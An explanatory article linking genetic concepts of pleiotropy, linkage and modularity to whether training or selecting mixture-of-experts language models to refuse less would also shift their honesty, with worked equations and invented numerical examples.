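# Modularity, Expert Routing and Pleiotropy in Trained Neural Networks

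## What pleiotropy, modules and mixtures of experts are

Pleiotropy is the term in genetics for one gene affecting several traits. A breeder who selects for one of those traits also changes the others. Something similar may happen in trained neural networks. Suppose a developer finds that a language model refuses too many harmless requests, and wants to reduce refusals without affecting honesty. The developer might train the model to refuse less, or pick a version that already does. Whether honesty also changes depends on which parts of the network produce the two behaviors. If the same parts produce both, honesty is likely to change too, but if separate parts produce them, the developer can change one without the other.

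Mixture-of-experts models are an obvious place to look for separate parts. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few experts process each piece of text. Widely studied open models with this design include DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Many developers of closed frontier models do not disclose their architectures, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and examine.

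### Pleiotropy, linkage and correlated response

The German geneticist Ludwig Plate coined the word "pleiotropy" in 1910. According to *Phenotypic screening of low molecular weight compounds is rich ground*, he called a unit of inheritance pleiotropic if "several characteristics are dependent upon it", and he expected those characteristics always to appear together. The textbook example, also used in *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, is phenylketonuria. A defect in one gene causes a shortage of the enzyme that converts the amino acid phenylalanine to tyrosine, which leads to intellectual disability, eczema and pigmentation problems.

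Many writers call a gene pleiotropic if it contributes to several traits, but according to *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, the term originally meant that a single mutation affects several traits. A gene can fit the first definition without any of its mutations fitting the second, because it is a long stretch of DNA and two mutations in it might each alter a different trait. Similarly, an expert in a neural network can hold millions of weights, and it could affect both refusal and honesty even if no single weight in it affected both.

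Linkage also makes traits change together, but the traits have separate causes that offspring inherit together. In 1905 the geneticists William Bateson, Edith Saunders and Reginald Punnett crossed purple-flowered sweet peas that had long pollen grains with red-flowered ones that had round grains, then let the offspring self-fertilize. If flower color and pollen shape had been inherited independently, the next generation would have had about 216 purple plants with long grains and 24 red plants with round ones. They counted 284 and 55. One gene sets the color and another the pollen shape, but the two genes lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit them together.

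Recombination, the reshuffling of chromosome segments when egg and sperm cells form, can eventually separate two linked genes that affect different traits, but it cannot split a single gene that affects both. Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, simulated populations of 5,000 individuals over 50,000 generations to compare the two arrangements. Even without recombination within the linked pairs, pleiotropic genes maintained a stronger correlation between the traits unless mutation rates were high. One mutation in a pleiotropic gene can shift both traits, while a linked pair needs two mutations.

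A correlated response is a change in one trait that results from selecting on another. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in American Holsteins, which breeders selected for milk from 1964 to 2004. Annual yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive, although nobody had selected for poor fertility. The University of Minnesota kept an unselected line under the same management throughout, and neither milk yield nor fertility changed in that line, which rules out feed and housing as the main cause. Ma and colleagues found 198 genes with known fertility functions in or near the regions of the genome that selection had altered, and concluded that harmful fertility effects had hitchhiked along with selection for milk. Fertility records alone could not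 have shown whether the same genes affected both traits or separate genes lay close together.

Researchers disagree about how extensive pleiotropy is in real organisms. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of how genes map to traits, contrasts studies that find modular structure, in which groups of genes affect groups of traits, with studies in which almost every gene affects many traits. It also compares organisms to artificial neural networks, whose behavior likewise emerges from a very large number of simple parts that interact in ways researchers poorly understand.

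### What stands for gene, trait and selection in a model

A trait of an AI model is any measurable property of its output, such as its accuracy on algebra problems or how often it refuses requests. A behavioral trait describes how the model acts across subjects, rather than what it knows or can do. Examples are honesty, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other terms carry over roughly as follows.

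| In genetics | In an AI model |
|---|---|
| Gene | A weight, neuron, expert, or direction in the activations |
| Mutation | A change to the weights |
| Variation | Differences between checkpoints, training runs or fine-tuned versions |
| Inheritance | Copying the weights, often with further training afterwards |
| Recombination | Combining the weights of two models |
| Selection | Training toward a trait, or choosing among finished models |

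Researchers have already compared AI development to biological evolution. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) finds that AI agents meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, because agents vary, new versions retain much from old ones, and some versions spread more than others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) documents this retention in public models. It traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and measures how traits pass from a base model to its fine-tuned descendants. The traits come from metadata and documentation, such as licenses and supported languages, so the study provides evidence about descent but almost none about how the models behave.

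Selection covers two different procedures, training and choosing. In training, the developer changes the weights of one model. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the model's error on the training examples. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes this as variation and selection inside a single network, with useful weight patterns growing and others shrinking. In choosing, the developer compares several finished models, or several checkpoints (copies saved at different moments of one training run), and keeps the one with the fewest refusals, without changing any weights. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) gives a formal model of choosing, with two lineages whose behavior never changes, so the population's average behavior can shift only as one lineage gains share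 from the other.

An identity from population genetics, the Price equation, separates the two. In the form that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives, the change in the average value of a trait $z$ over one generation is

$$\bar z(t+1)-\bar z(t)=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z'_n-z_n).$$

Here $f$ is fitness, which for AI systems Harris takes to be the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants, and $\bar f$ is average fitness. The share of type $n$ after selection is $x_n^{\text{sel}}$, and $z'_n$ is the average trait value among the offspring of type $n$. When a developer chooses among models and copies the winner exactly, offspring have the same trait values as their parents, so only the covariance remains. If the developer instead trains a single model, the covariance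 is zero because there is no variation between models, and the whole change comes from the sum on the right.

In an invented example, four checkpoints refuse 10, 8, 6 and 4% of harmless requests and answer honestly 90, 88, 84 and 82% of the time. The developer keeps only the fourth because it refuses the least. Its relative fitness $f/\bar f$ is 4 and that of the others is 0, so the covariance between relative fitness and honesty is $82-86=-4$. Average honesty falls by four percentage points even though the developer selected only on refusals. This drop doesn't show that refusals and honesty have a common cause, because the weights that make the fourth checkpoint less honest may not affect refusals.

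Linkage is complete when a model is copied, because all its weights are copied together. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) observes that AI models typically do not produce offspring by combining parameters, though exceptions exist, so recombination rarely separates two traits. Training is less constrained, because gradient descent can in principle change the weights behind refusal without changing those behind honesty. Pleiotropy makes this harder, since some weights affect both traits. Training can also reduce honesty along with refusals if the examples that show fewer refusals happen to contain less honest answers.

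The problem of selecting whole copies also arises in water fleas, which can reproduce by cloning. In *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012) collected 600 females from each of four Michigan lakes, raised clonal lines from them, and kept about ten of the largest-bodied and ten of the smallest-bodied clones per lake. Selecting on body size also changed other traits, including reproductive output and adult growth rate. To find out why, they compared lakes where the animals reproduce sexually more or less often. If pleiotropy caused the correlated responses, they should be the same in every lake. If chance linkage caused them, they should be weaker where sex is frequent. Several traits instead responded more strongly where sex was frequent, and Dudycha and colleagues concluded that selection had favored particular combinations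 of traits. A developer with several checkpoints can't make this comparison and has to look inside the network.

### Weights, neurons and subspaces

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with the input.

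A layer's activations are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A subspace is a set of directions in that space, which need not line up with single neurons. Suppose that two neurons carry two quantities, $a$ for "refuse this" and $b$ for "this statement is false", and that the first neuron's activation is $a+b$ and the second's is $a-b$. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the activations are 4 and 2. Later layers can recover $a$ as half the sum and $b$ as half the difference. Setting the first neuron to zero changes both, because half the sum is now 1 and half the difference is −1. But removing the direction in which both neurons increase equally subtracts $(3,3)$ from $(4,2)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$. This sets $a$ to 0 and keeps $b$ at 1, so the quantities are fully separable even though each neuron affects both.

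*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tests for separation at three levels: disjoint sets of neurons, subspaces found by rotating the activations, and subspaces found by a more general linear map. Its central point is that a network can lack separation at the level of neurons and still have it at the other two.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Three features in two neurons cannot all be at right angles to one another. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, removing one also removes a quarter of the signal of each of the others. Superposition can still work well because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains that one consequence is polysemantic neurons, which activate for several unrelated concepts.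 Saha and colleagues distinguish superposition, which concerns how features are stored, from modularity, which concerns whether one computation can fail while another continues.

*Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) reports that modularity has no agreed definition beyond the idea that an entity breaks down into sub-entities. A network is structurally modular when some of its parts connect more strongly within themselves than to each other. It is functionally modular when removing any one part eliminates one function and does little harm to the others. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, two densely connected clusters of neurons could both contribute to everything the network does.

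### What a lesion shows

Much work on specialization starts from selectivity. A researcher records activations and finds a neuron that is active on, for example, harmful requests and inactive otherwise. Saha and colleagues call selectivity a proxy, and it does not establish that refusal depends on the neuron. Other neurons may carry the same information, so that the model refuses just as often without this one, or later layers may not use its activation. In the two-neuron example, by contrast, refusal depends on both neurons, although neither is used only for refusal.

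Testing whether a behavior needs a particular part of a model requires a lesion, also called ablation. The experimenter switches off chosen neurons, weights, experts or directions and measures what the model loses. If removing part A harms refusal but not honesty, this suggests that refusal depends on A more than honesty does. But refusal may just be more fragile, so that almost any damage would harm it first. A double dissociation rules out this explanation because it also includes a part B whose removal harms honesty but not refusal.

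Researchers can collect the results for many parts and functions in a damage matrix, a table of how much removing each part harms each function. The invented figures below are in percentage points of performance lost.

| Network | Part removed | Loss in refusal | Loss in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | A | 40 | 2 |
| Modular | B | 3 | 35 |
| Overlapping | A | 40 | 28 |
| Overlapping | B | 25 | 35 |

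In the modular network, only the diagonal entries are large. In the overlapping network, weakening part A to reduce refusals would also reduce honesty considerably. A record of which part is most active for each function could look the same for both networks.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of repeated blocks. In each block, an attention layer lets a token take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layer in some or all blocks with $E$ parallel experts and a router. The experts are usually feed-forward networks, and the router is a small learned component that determines which of them process a token. Lasy and colleagues give 8 to 128 experts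 per layer as typical, and cite models that use only 2 to 15% of their parameters on any one input.

For a token with the vector $x$, the layer works in four steps. The router multiplies $x$ by its weight matrix $W_r$, which gives one score per expert, $h(x)=W_r\,x$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{\exp(h(x)_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{E}\exp(h(x)_j)}.$$

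The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a set $\mathcal T$, and does not run the others. Its output is the weighted sum

$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Designs vary in detail. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, a survey, describe a common version that adds random noise to the scores, so that training does not settle on a few experts early, and applies the softmax only after discarding all but the top $k$.

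A small case shows the arithmetic. Let there be four experts, $k=2$, and a token with the vector $x=(1,1)$. Let the router's rows for the four experts be $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Multiplying each row by $x$ gives the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0, and the softmax turns these into 0.237, 0.032, 0.644 and 0.087. Experts 3 and 1 win. If expert 3 outputs $(2,0)$ and expert 1 outputs $(0,4)$, then

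$$y=0.644\cdot(2,0)+0.237\cdot(0,4)\approx(1.29,\;0.95).$$

If the softmax is applied last, the weights of the two selected experts are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is about $(1.46, 1.08)$. Suppose a second token has the vector $(2,-1)$. Its scores are 2, 1, 1 and 3, so it goes to experts 4 and 1. Expert 3 has processed only the first token, but expert 1 has processed both, so a change to expert 1's weights that alters the output for one token may also alter it for the other.

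Left alone, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest never learn much. Developers therefore add a load-balancing term to the training loss, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$L_{\text{balance}}=\alpha\sum_{i} f_i\,P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that expert $i$ receives, $P_i$ is its average routing probability, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the term counts. With four experts and one expert per token, a perfectly even split makes the sum 0.25, and sending every token to one expert with certainty makes it 1. The term keeps the hardware busy and all the experts in training. It can also work against specialization, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because an even spread may require sending a token somewhere other than to the expert best suited to it. What experts do come to specialize in is an empirical matter, and Lasy and colleagues doubt that it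 is whole subjects.

### What all tokens still share

Tokens that share no experts still use many of the same weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the weights of a mixture-of-experts model as $\theta=(\theta_{\text{shared}},\theta_1,\dots,\theta_E,\theta_{\text{router}})$. Every input uses the shared weights, which include the attention layers, but only some of the expert weights, and the router's weights determine which ones. The router receives only the token's vector, with no task label, so the whole model is still one fixed function of its input.

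The layers are also connected through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its output to. In the example, the first token leaves the layer with $(1,1)+(1.29,0.95)=(2.29,1.95)$, which is the input to the next block. Removing an expert in an early layer therefore changes the input to later attention layers and experts. It may also change the scores of later routers and so send tokens to different experts.

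Behavioral traits like refusal can appear in many domains, meaning kinds of input text such as code, medicine or Spanish. Even if a mixture-of-experts model had one expert for each domain, whatever produces refusals would have to sit in many experts or in the parts that every token uses. A developer therefore could not control it by adjusting a single expert.

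## When modularity prevents a correlated response: theory from evolutionary genetics

A developer who wants a model to refuse less often without changing its honesty has a problem that organisms also have, since a change that improves one function can harm another. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, argued that complex organisms can keep adapting because their genotype-phenotype map is modular. This map determines which traits a mutation alters, and by how much.

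Part of their case came from computer science. In an evolutionary algorithm, a programmer encodes candidate solutions as data, makes random changes to them and keeps the ones that perform best. In 1959 Friedberg tried this on computer programs, but random changes to their code scrambled their behavior and nothing improved. In work published in 1992, Koza swapped whole branches between programs and evolved ones that did well on complex tasks. Both relied on random variation and selection, but they differed in what a random change did to a program.

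Wagner and Altenberg reasoned that improvements can accumulate only if improving one part does not, on average, undo earlier improvements elsewhere. Changes to a gene that affects every function will rarely meet this condition, and the number of possible interactions grows very quickly as an organism gains parts. Many mutations must therefore have limited effects. Wagner and Altenberg call a genotype-phenotype map modular if genes mainly affect traits that serve the same function and less often affect traits that serve different ones. In their illustration, three genes act mostly on four traits that serve one function, and three other genes act mostly on three traits that serve another. A few weak effects cross between the groups, so modularity in this sense is a matter of degree.

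One of their examples is *eyeless*, a gene in fruit flies. When Halder and colleagues switched it on in the wings, legs and antennae, eyes grew there, with cornea, pigment and photoreceptors. Changing one gene's activity produced whole eyes in new places while preserving the relations among their parts.

### Four loci and two traits

Wagner and Altenberg's argument is qualitative. To work out how much a second trait changes under a given map, geneticists use an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

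$$\Delta\bar z = G\beta.$$

Here $\Delta\bar z$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient $\beta$ lists how much relative fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay constant. The matrix $G$ has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere. If selection acts only on the first of two traits, with $\beta=(1,0)$, the correlated response of the second trait is $G_{12}$, the genetic covariance between them.

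To trace that covariance back to genes, Pavlicev and Hansen (2011), in *Genotype-Phenotype Maps Maximizing Evolvability*, write

$$G = BVB^{\mathsf T}.$$

$B$ has one row per trait and one column per locus, a locus being a place in the genome where individuals may differ. Each entry is the effect of one locus on one trait. $V$ holds the amount of variation at each locus on its diagonal, and the covariances between loci off it. A covariance between loci means that particular variants occur together more or less often than chance would produce, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Multiplying out the matrices gives

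$$G_{12}=\sum_j b_{1j}\,b_{2j}\,V_{jj}+\sum_{j\neq k} b_{1j}\,b_{2k}\,V_{jk}.$$

The first sum is the contribution of pleiotropy, because a locus adds to it only by affecting both traits. The second sum is nonzero only if there is covariance between loci. Pavlicev and Hansen assume there is none, so in their model pleiotropy causes all the covariance between traits.

The four invented cases below each have four loci with a variance of 1, and selection acts only on trait 1.

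| Case | Effects of loci 1–4 on trait 1 | Effects of loci 1–4 on trait 2 | Covariance between loci | Change in traits 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | none | (2, 0) |
| Leaky | 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1 | none | (2.08, 0.8) |
| Cancelling | 1, 1, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, −0.2, 1, 1 | none | (2.08, 0) |
| Linked | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 between loci 1 and 3 | (2, 0.5) |

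In the leaky case, each locus affects its secondary trait only a fifth as strongly as its main one. But all four leaks have the same sign, so each adds $1\times 0.2$ to the covariance, and trait 2 changes 38% as much as trait 1. In the cancelling case, every locus is pleiotropic and the leaks are just as large, but their contributions to the covariance are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which sum to zero, so trait 2 does not respond. In the linked case, the map is perfectly modular, but trait 2 still changes because individuals with higher values at locus 1 tend to have higher values at locus 3, so selecting for the first also increases the second.

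A breeder who saw only the last column could not tell a modular map from one whose effects cancel. If trait 2 did change, the breeder still could not tell whether leakage or linkage was the cause.

### Independent change without modules

Pavlicev and Hansen set out to find the map that best allows one trait to change while another stays where it is. Their measure is conditional evolvability, the response of a trait to selection when stabilizing selection, which favors intermediate values, holds the others near their optimum. For trait 1 of two traits it is

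$$c_1=G_{11}-\frac{G_{12}^2}{G_{22}}.$$

This quantity is close to what the developer wants to know about refusal and honesty. It is 2 for the modular map, 1.77 for the leaky one, 2.08 for the cancelling one and 1.88 for the linked one. The cancelling map has a slightly higher value than the modular map because all four of its loci supply some variation in trait 1, compared with two in the modular map.

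The advantage grows if the loci affect both traits equally. Let the effects on trait 1 be (1, 1, 1, 1) and those on trait 2 be (1, 1, −1, −1). The covariance is still zero, but $G_{11}$ is now 4, and selection on trait 1 produces a change of (4, 0), twice the response of the modular map. Pavlicev and Hansen prove that this arrangement, in which half the loci affect the two traits in the same direction and half in opposite directions, is the best possible when all loci vary equally and a locus's effect on one trait does not depend on how many others it affects. If each locus instead has a fixed total effect to divide among traits, modular and cancelling maps do equally well. So modularity is not necessary for independent change, and it can reduce the variation available to selection.

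Real loci don't vary equally, because mutation adds variation and stabilizing selection removes it. A pleiotropic locus is under selection through both traits, so it tends to keep less variation than a modular one. Whether this outweighs the benefit of having more loci per trait depends on how frequent mutations are and how large their effects are. Suppose stabilizing selection is four times as strong on one trait as on the other. If mutations are rare and have large effects, Pavlicev and Hansen's formulas give an average conditional evolvability, over all directions of selection, of 1 unit for the modular map and 0.8 for the fully cancelling map. If mutations are frequent and have small effects, the averages are 0.35 for the modular map and 0.45 for the cancelling map (in a different unit, so the two pairs are not comparable). With these frequent, small mutations, the cancelling map has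 the higher average until selection is about 14 times as strong on one trait as on the other.

But cancellation is fragile, because selection uses up variation as favored variants spread through a population. If everyone in the cancelling case comes to carry the same variant at locus 2, its variance drops to zero. The remaining products are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and selection on trait 1 now changes the traits by (1.08, 0.2). In the modular case, the same loss of variation gives (1, 0). Pavlicev and Hansen point out that changes in the frequency of variants easily create a covariance in a cancelling map, but can do so in a modular map only through linkage disequilibrium. They expect modularity to have the greater long-term advantage for traits that always face separate demands. They suggest that pleiotropy may be better if the favored combination of traits changes often.

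They also cite Baatz and Wagner, who showed earlier that pleiotropy can slow a response to selection even when the covariance is zero. Selection on the average of one trait may increase the variance of another, and stabilizing selection on that other trait then resists the change.

The theory so far treats the entries of $B$ as fixed, but Pavličev and Cheverud (2015), in *Constraints Evolve*, argue that they can change because a gene's effects depend on the other genes present and on the environment. In φX174, a virus that infects bacteria, one mutation affected one or both of two traits (rate of attachment to the host and reproductive success), depending on which variant the virus carried at a second site. In maize, a mutation called *opaque-2* doubled the amount of lysine, a nutrient, in the kernel's starchy tissue. It also made the seeds soft and light, and the corn more bitter and more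 vulnerable to insects. Breeders later found variants of other genes that suppressed these side effects. By breeding them in, they removed the correlated response and produced hard, high-lysine kernels without splitting the *opaque-2* gene.

### Modules that match what selection acts on

Modularity is not sufficient for independent change either, both because of linkage and because a map is modular only with respect to particular traits, while selection may act on different ones. Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that the benefits usually credited to modularity come from an alignment between the directions in which organisms vary and the directions of selection. He thinks modules may make this alignment easier to achieve but don't guarantee it.

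An invented network shows the difference. It has two experts, one that processes only medical text and one that processes only legal text. Changing the medical expert alters accuracy in medicine and nothing else, and the same holds for the legal expert and law. With respect to those two traits the network is perfectly modular. Now the developer measures refusal and honesty instead, each across both subjects, and a unit change in either expert raises refusal by 1 and honesty by 0.5. With refusal in the first row and honesty in the second,

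$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=BB^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Selecting for fewer refusals, with $\beta=(-1,0)$, gives a change of $(-2,-1)$, so honesty falls half as much as refusal even though the experts are independent of each other. This happens because the experts are divided by subject, while the developer selected on traits that cut across subjects.

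A match between genes and functions was already part of Wagner and Altenberg's argument, and they tried to explain how it could arise. Stabilizing selection on all traits is an unlikely cause, because it favors suppressing every effect of mutation. A more plausible cause is directional selection on one function combined with stabilizing selection on the others, which favors suppressing specifically the effects that connect the selected function to the rest. But this process is slow. In their simulation of 200 individuals with 100 genes, the variability of the selected trait kept changing for about 4,000 generations, while the trait itself moved by about 14 environmental standard deviations. They thought there was too little evidence to judge whether this mechanism explains the modularity of real organisms.

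### How pleiotropic real genes are

Biologists disagree about which of these maps organisms have. Günter Wagner and Jianzhi Zhang hold that pleiotropy is restricted and modular. Researchers have estimated pleiotropy by mapping the loci behind groups of traits, and by deleting or silencing genes in yeast, worms and mice and recording which traits change. The median gene or locus in such data affects only a few percent of the traits scored.

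In *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, Hill and Zhang (2012; a different Zhang) dispute the inference. They analyzed models in which every locus affects every trait, by varying amounts, and counted how many effects would test as statistically significant. These models gave results similar to the experimental ones, including apparent modules. They concluded that claims about how pleiotropy limits evolution are not robust.

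An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose that a gene affects all of 100 traits, that the effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, and that their typical size equals the measurement error. A strict test, with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, detects about 2 of the 100 effects. A looser test, with a rate of one in 20, detects about 17. If the typical effect is three times the measurement error, even the strict test detects about 30. A gene with detected effects on a few percent of traits may therefore affect only a few traits, or it may affect all of them, most of them weakly. The size of the weak effects matters because in the leaky case they caused a large correlated response.

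Researchers also disagree about whether surveys of pleiotropy should include lethal mutations. Paaby and Rockman (2012), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, warned of conceptual difficulties in the genomic work on the extent of pleiotropy. Zhang and Wagner objected that deletions that kill the organism are uninformative, because such mutations cannot contribute to evolution. Paaby and Rockman (2013) replied that this was their point. If some mutations are too pleiotropic ever to contribute to evolution, then pleiotropy constrains it, and a survey that leaves them out underestimates the constraint. Similarly, if removing some neurons makes a neural network's output useless, leaving those neurons out of the analysis would make the network look more modular than it is.

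Pavlicev and Hansen mention a reason to expect widespread pleiotropy even without detecting individual effects. Very many genes influence a typical quantitative trait, and the genome has a limited number of genes, so most genes must influence many traits. They also warn against treating a low average number of traits per gene as evidence of modularity. If one gene affects traits A and B, a second B and C, a third C and D, and a fourth D and A, then each gene affects only two traits, but no group of traits is separate from the rest.

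The amount of pleiotropy a study detects also depends on the environments in which it measures fitness. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* modeled the fitness of hundreds of adaptive mutants in many environments. In the environment where they had evolved, the mutants together affected only a few traits that mattered for fitness. In other environments, different mutants had different side effects. Testing only in the original environment would have missed most of the pleiotropy. Biologists are still debating the issue. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared patterns of pleiotropy in humans and mice using large databases, including the UK Biobank and Finland's FinnGen.

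### From genes to gradient steps

None of these geneticists wrote about training neural networks. The derivations below extend their mathematics, using the standard first-order approximation for a small change, and the numerical examples are invented.

Let $\theta$ be the list of all the weights in a model, and let $f_A(\theta)$ and $f_B(\theta)$ measure two traits, such as the average probability of refusing a set of requests and the average probability of answering a set of questions truthfully. The gradient $g_A$ lists how fast $f_A$ changes as each weight increases, and $g_B$ does the same for $f_B$. A training step that raises trait A changes the weights by $\eta\,g_A$, where $\eta$ is a small number, the step size. (To lower the trait, reverse the sign.) The resulting change in trait B is approximately

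$$\Delta f_B\approx \eta\; g_A\cdot g_B=\eta\sum_i g_{A,i}\,g_{B,i}.$$

A weight adds to the sum only if it affects both traits at that moment, so weights take the place of loci and the inner product takes the place of the covariance. To see that this is Lande's equation, stack the gradients of all the traits as the rows of a matrix $J$ and let $\beta$ list how strongly the developer trains on each trait. Then

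$$\Delta f\approx\eta\,JJ^{\mathsf T}\beta.$$

$J$ corresponds to $B$, and $V$ is the identity matrix, so the first three cases in the table carry over directly. With four weights and a step size of 0.01, the modular network changes by (0.02, 0), the leaky one by (0.0208, 0.008), and the cancelling one by (0.0208, 0). The linked case has no counterpart in a plain gradient step, because each weight moves only in proportion to its own gradient.

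Developers rarely use plain gradient steps, however. Common optimizers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, which changes the diagonal of $V$. If the optimizer moves weight 1 in the cancelling network twice as far as the others, the products become 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and trait B changes by 0.002. In the modular network, scaling doesn't change trait B because every product is zero. Freezing some weights amounts to setting their entries in $V$ to zero, which can also stop the products from cancelling.

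Disjoint weights and cancellation also have different effects over many steps. Take a network with two weights that both start at 1, and let $f_A=w_1+w_2$ and $f_B=w_1-\tfrac12 w_2^2$. The gradients at the start are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so their inner product is zero. A step of size 0.1 along the gradient of trait A moves both weights to 1.1, which raises trait A by 0.2 and lowers trait B by only 0.005. But the gradient of trait B is now $(1,-1.1)$, so the inner product is −0.1 and the next step lowers trait B further. After ten steps, trait A has risen by 2 and trait B has dropped by 0.5. If trait B instead depended only on a third weight, it would not change, however long the training lasted. Fine-tuning usually takes many steps, so a zero inner product at the start is weaker evidence of independence than having no shared weights.

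The same formula covers training examples that combine fewer refusals with less honest answers. If trait A is the probability of answering instead of refusing, the training direction is then, say, $g_A-0.1\,g_B$ instead of $g_A$, and trait B changes by about

$$\eta\left(g_A\cdot g_B-0.1\,|g_B|^2\right),$$

which is negative even when the two traits share no weights. In Lande's terms this is selection on both traits, $\beta=(1,-0.1)$. Separate modules do nothing to prevent it, and only a change in the examples would.

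### When a router switches experts

In a mixture-of-experts model the inner product splits into contributions from the shared weights, the router and each expert $e$:

$$\Delta f_B\approx\eta\Big(g_A^{\text{shared}}\cdot g_B^{\text{shared}}+g_A^{\text{router}}\cdot g_B^{\text{router}}+\sum_e g_A^{e}\cdot g_B^{e}\Big).$$

An expert receives a gradient only from the tokens it processes. If no expert processes tokens from both the refusal prompts and the honesty prompts, every term in the sum over experts is zero, but the other two terms may not be. Those two terms need not be small even though experts hold most of a model's weights, because the size of a contribution depends on how strongly the weights affect the traits, not on how many there are.

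The formula also assumes that the traits change smoothly with the weights, and a router that keeps only the top-scoring experts breaks this assumption. Consider a layer with two experts that uses one per token. For a token from the honesty prompts, the scores are 1.00 and 0.99, so the router picks expert 1. A quantity that later layers use for honesty is 3 in expert 1's output and −1 in expert 2's. The softmax gives expert 1 a weight of 0.5025, so the quantity is 1.51 in the layer's output. A training step on refusal then slightly changes the attention weights in an earlier layer. This changes the router's input and raises expert 2's score by 0.02. The router now picks expert 2, and the quantity falls to −0.50.

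A gradient treats the choice of expert as fixed, so it would predict that the weight of expert 1 falls from 0.5025 to 0.4975 and that the output falls from 1.51 to 1.49. The predicted change is −0.015, and the actual change is −2.01.

A smaller step does not fix this on average. If a step moves 1% of tokens across a tie, a step one-tenth as large moves about 0.1%, so the total effect of switching shrinks in proportion to the step size. The change that the inner product predicts shrinks in the same proportion, so the omitted part stays about as large relative to it. If 1% of tokens jump by −2.01, the average output falls by 0.02, more than the fall of 0.015 that the gradient predicts for each token. Switching matters less if experts with nearly tied scores produce similar outputs, or if jumps in opposite directions offset one another. How often that happens is an empirical question.

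Switching also means that two traits may not be independent even if they use different experts. Before the switch, the honesty token did not pass through expert 2, so expert 2 contributed nothing to the inner product. Training on refusal could have changed expert 2 a great deal without any visible effect on honesty. Once the router sends the token there, all those changes affect honesty at once.

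### Choosing among finished models

When a developer compares finished models and keeps one, no gradient step takes place. The variation that matters is now the variation among the candidates, and $G=BVB^{\mathsf T}$ applies with $V$ as the covariance of the weights across them. In a perfectly modular network, where weights in module 1 affect only trait A and weights in module 2 affect only trait B, the formula for the covariance reduces to

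$$G_{12}=\sum_{j\in\text{module 1}}\;\sum_{k\in\text{module 2}} b_{Aj}\,b_{Bk}\,V_{jk}.$$

This is the linked case from the table. Modularity removes every pleiotropic term but does not change the covariance between modules, because selecting a candidate selects both of its modules.

There are two reasons to expect such a covariance. One is that checkpoints from the same training run differ mainly in how long they trained, and both modules changed over that time. In the earlier example of four checkpoints, refusals and honesty fell together. Even if separate modules had produced the two trends, choosing the checkpoint with the fewest refusals would also mean taking its honesty module.

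The other reason is chance. With only a few candidates, modules that vary independently will still look correlated. If the trait values are normally distributed, the correlation between two independent traits across $n$ models typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four models, 0.33 for ten and 0.1 for a hundred. Unlike a shared history, chance does not shift honesty in a consistent direction, so choosing the model that refuses least would leave honesty unchanged on average. But a developer chooses only once, and the chosen model's honesty is as unpredictable as that of a candidate drawn at random.

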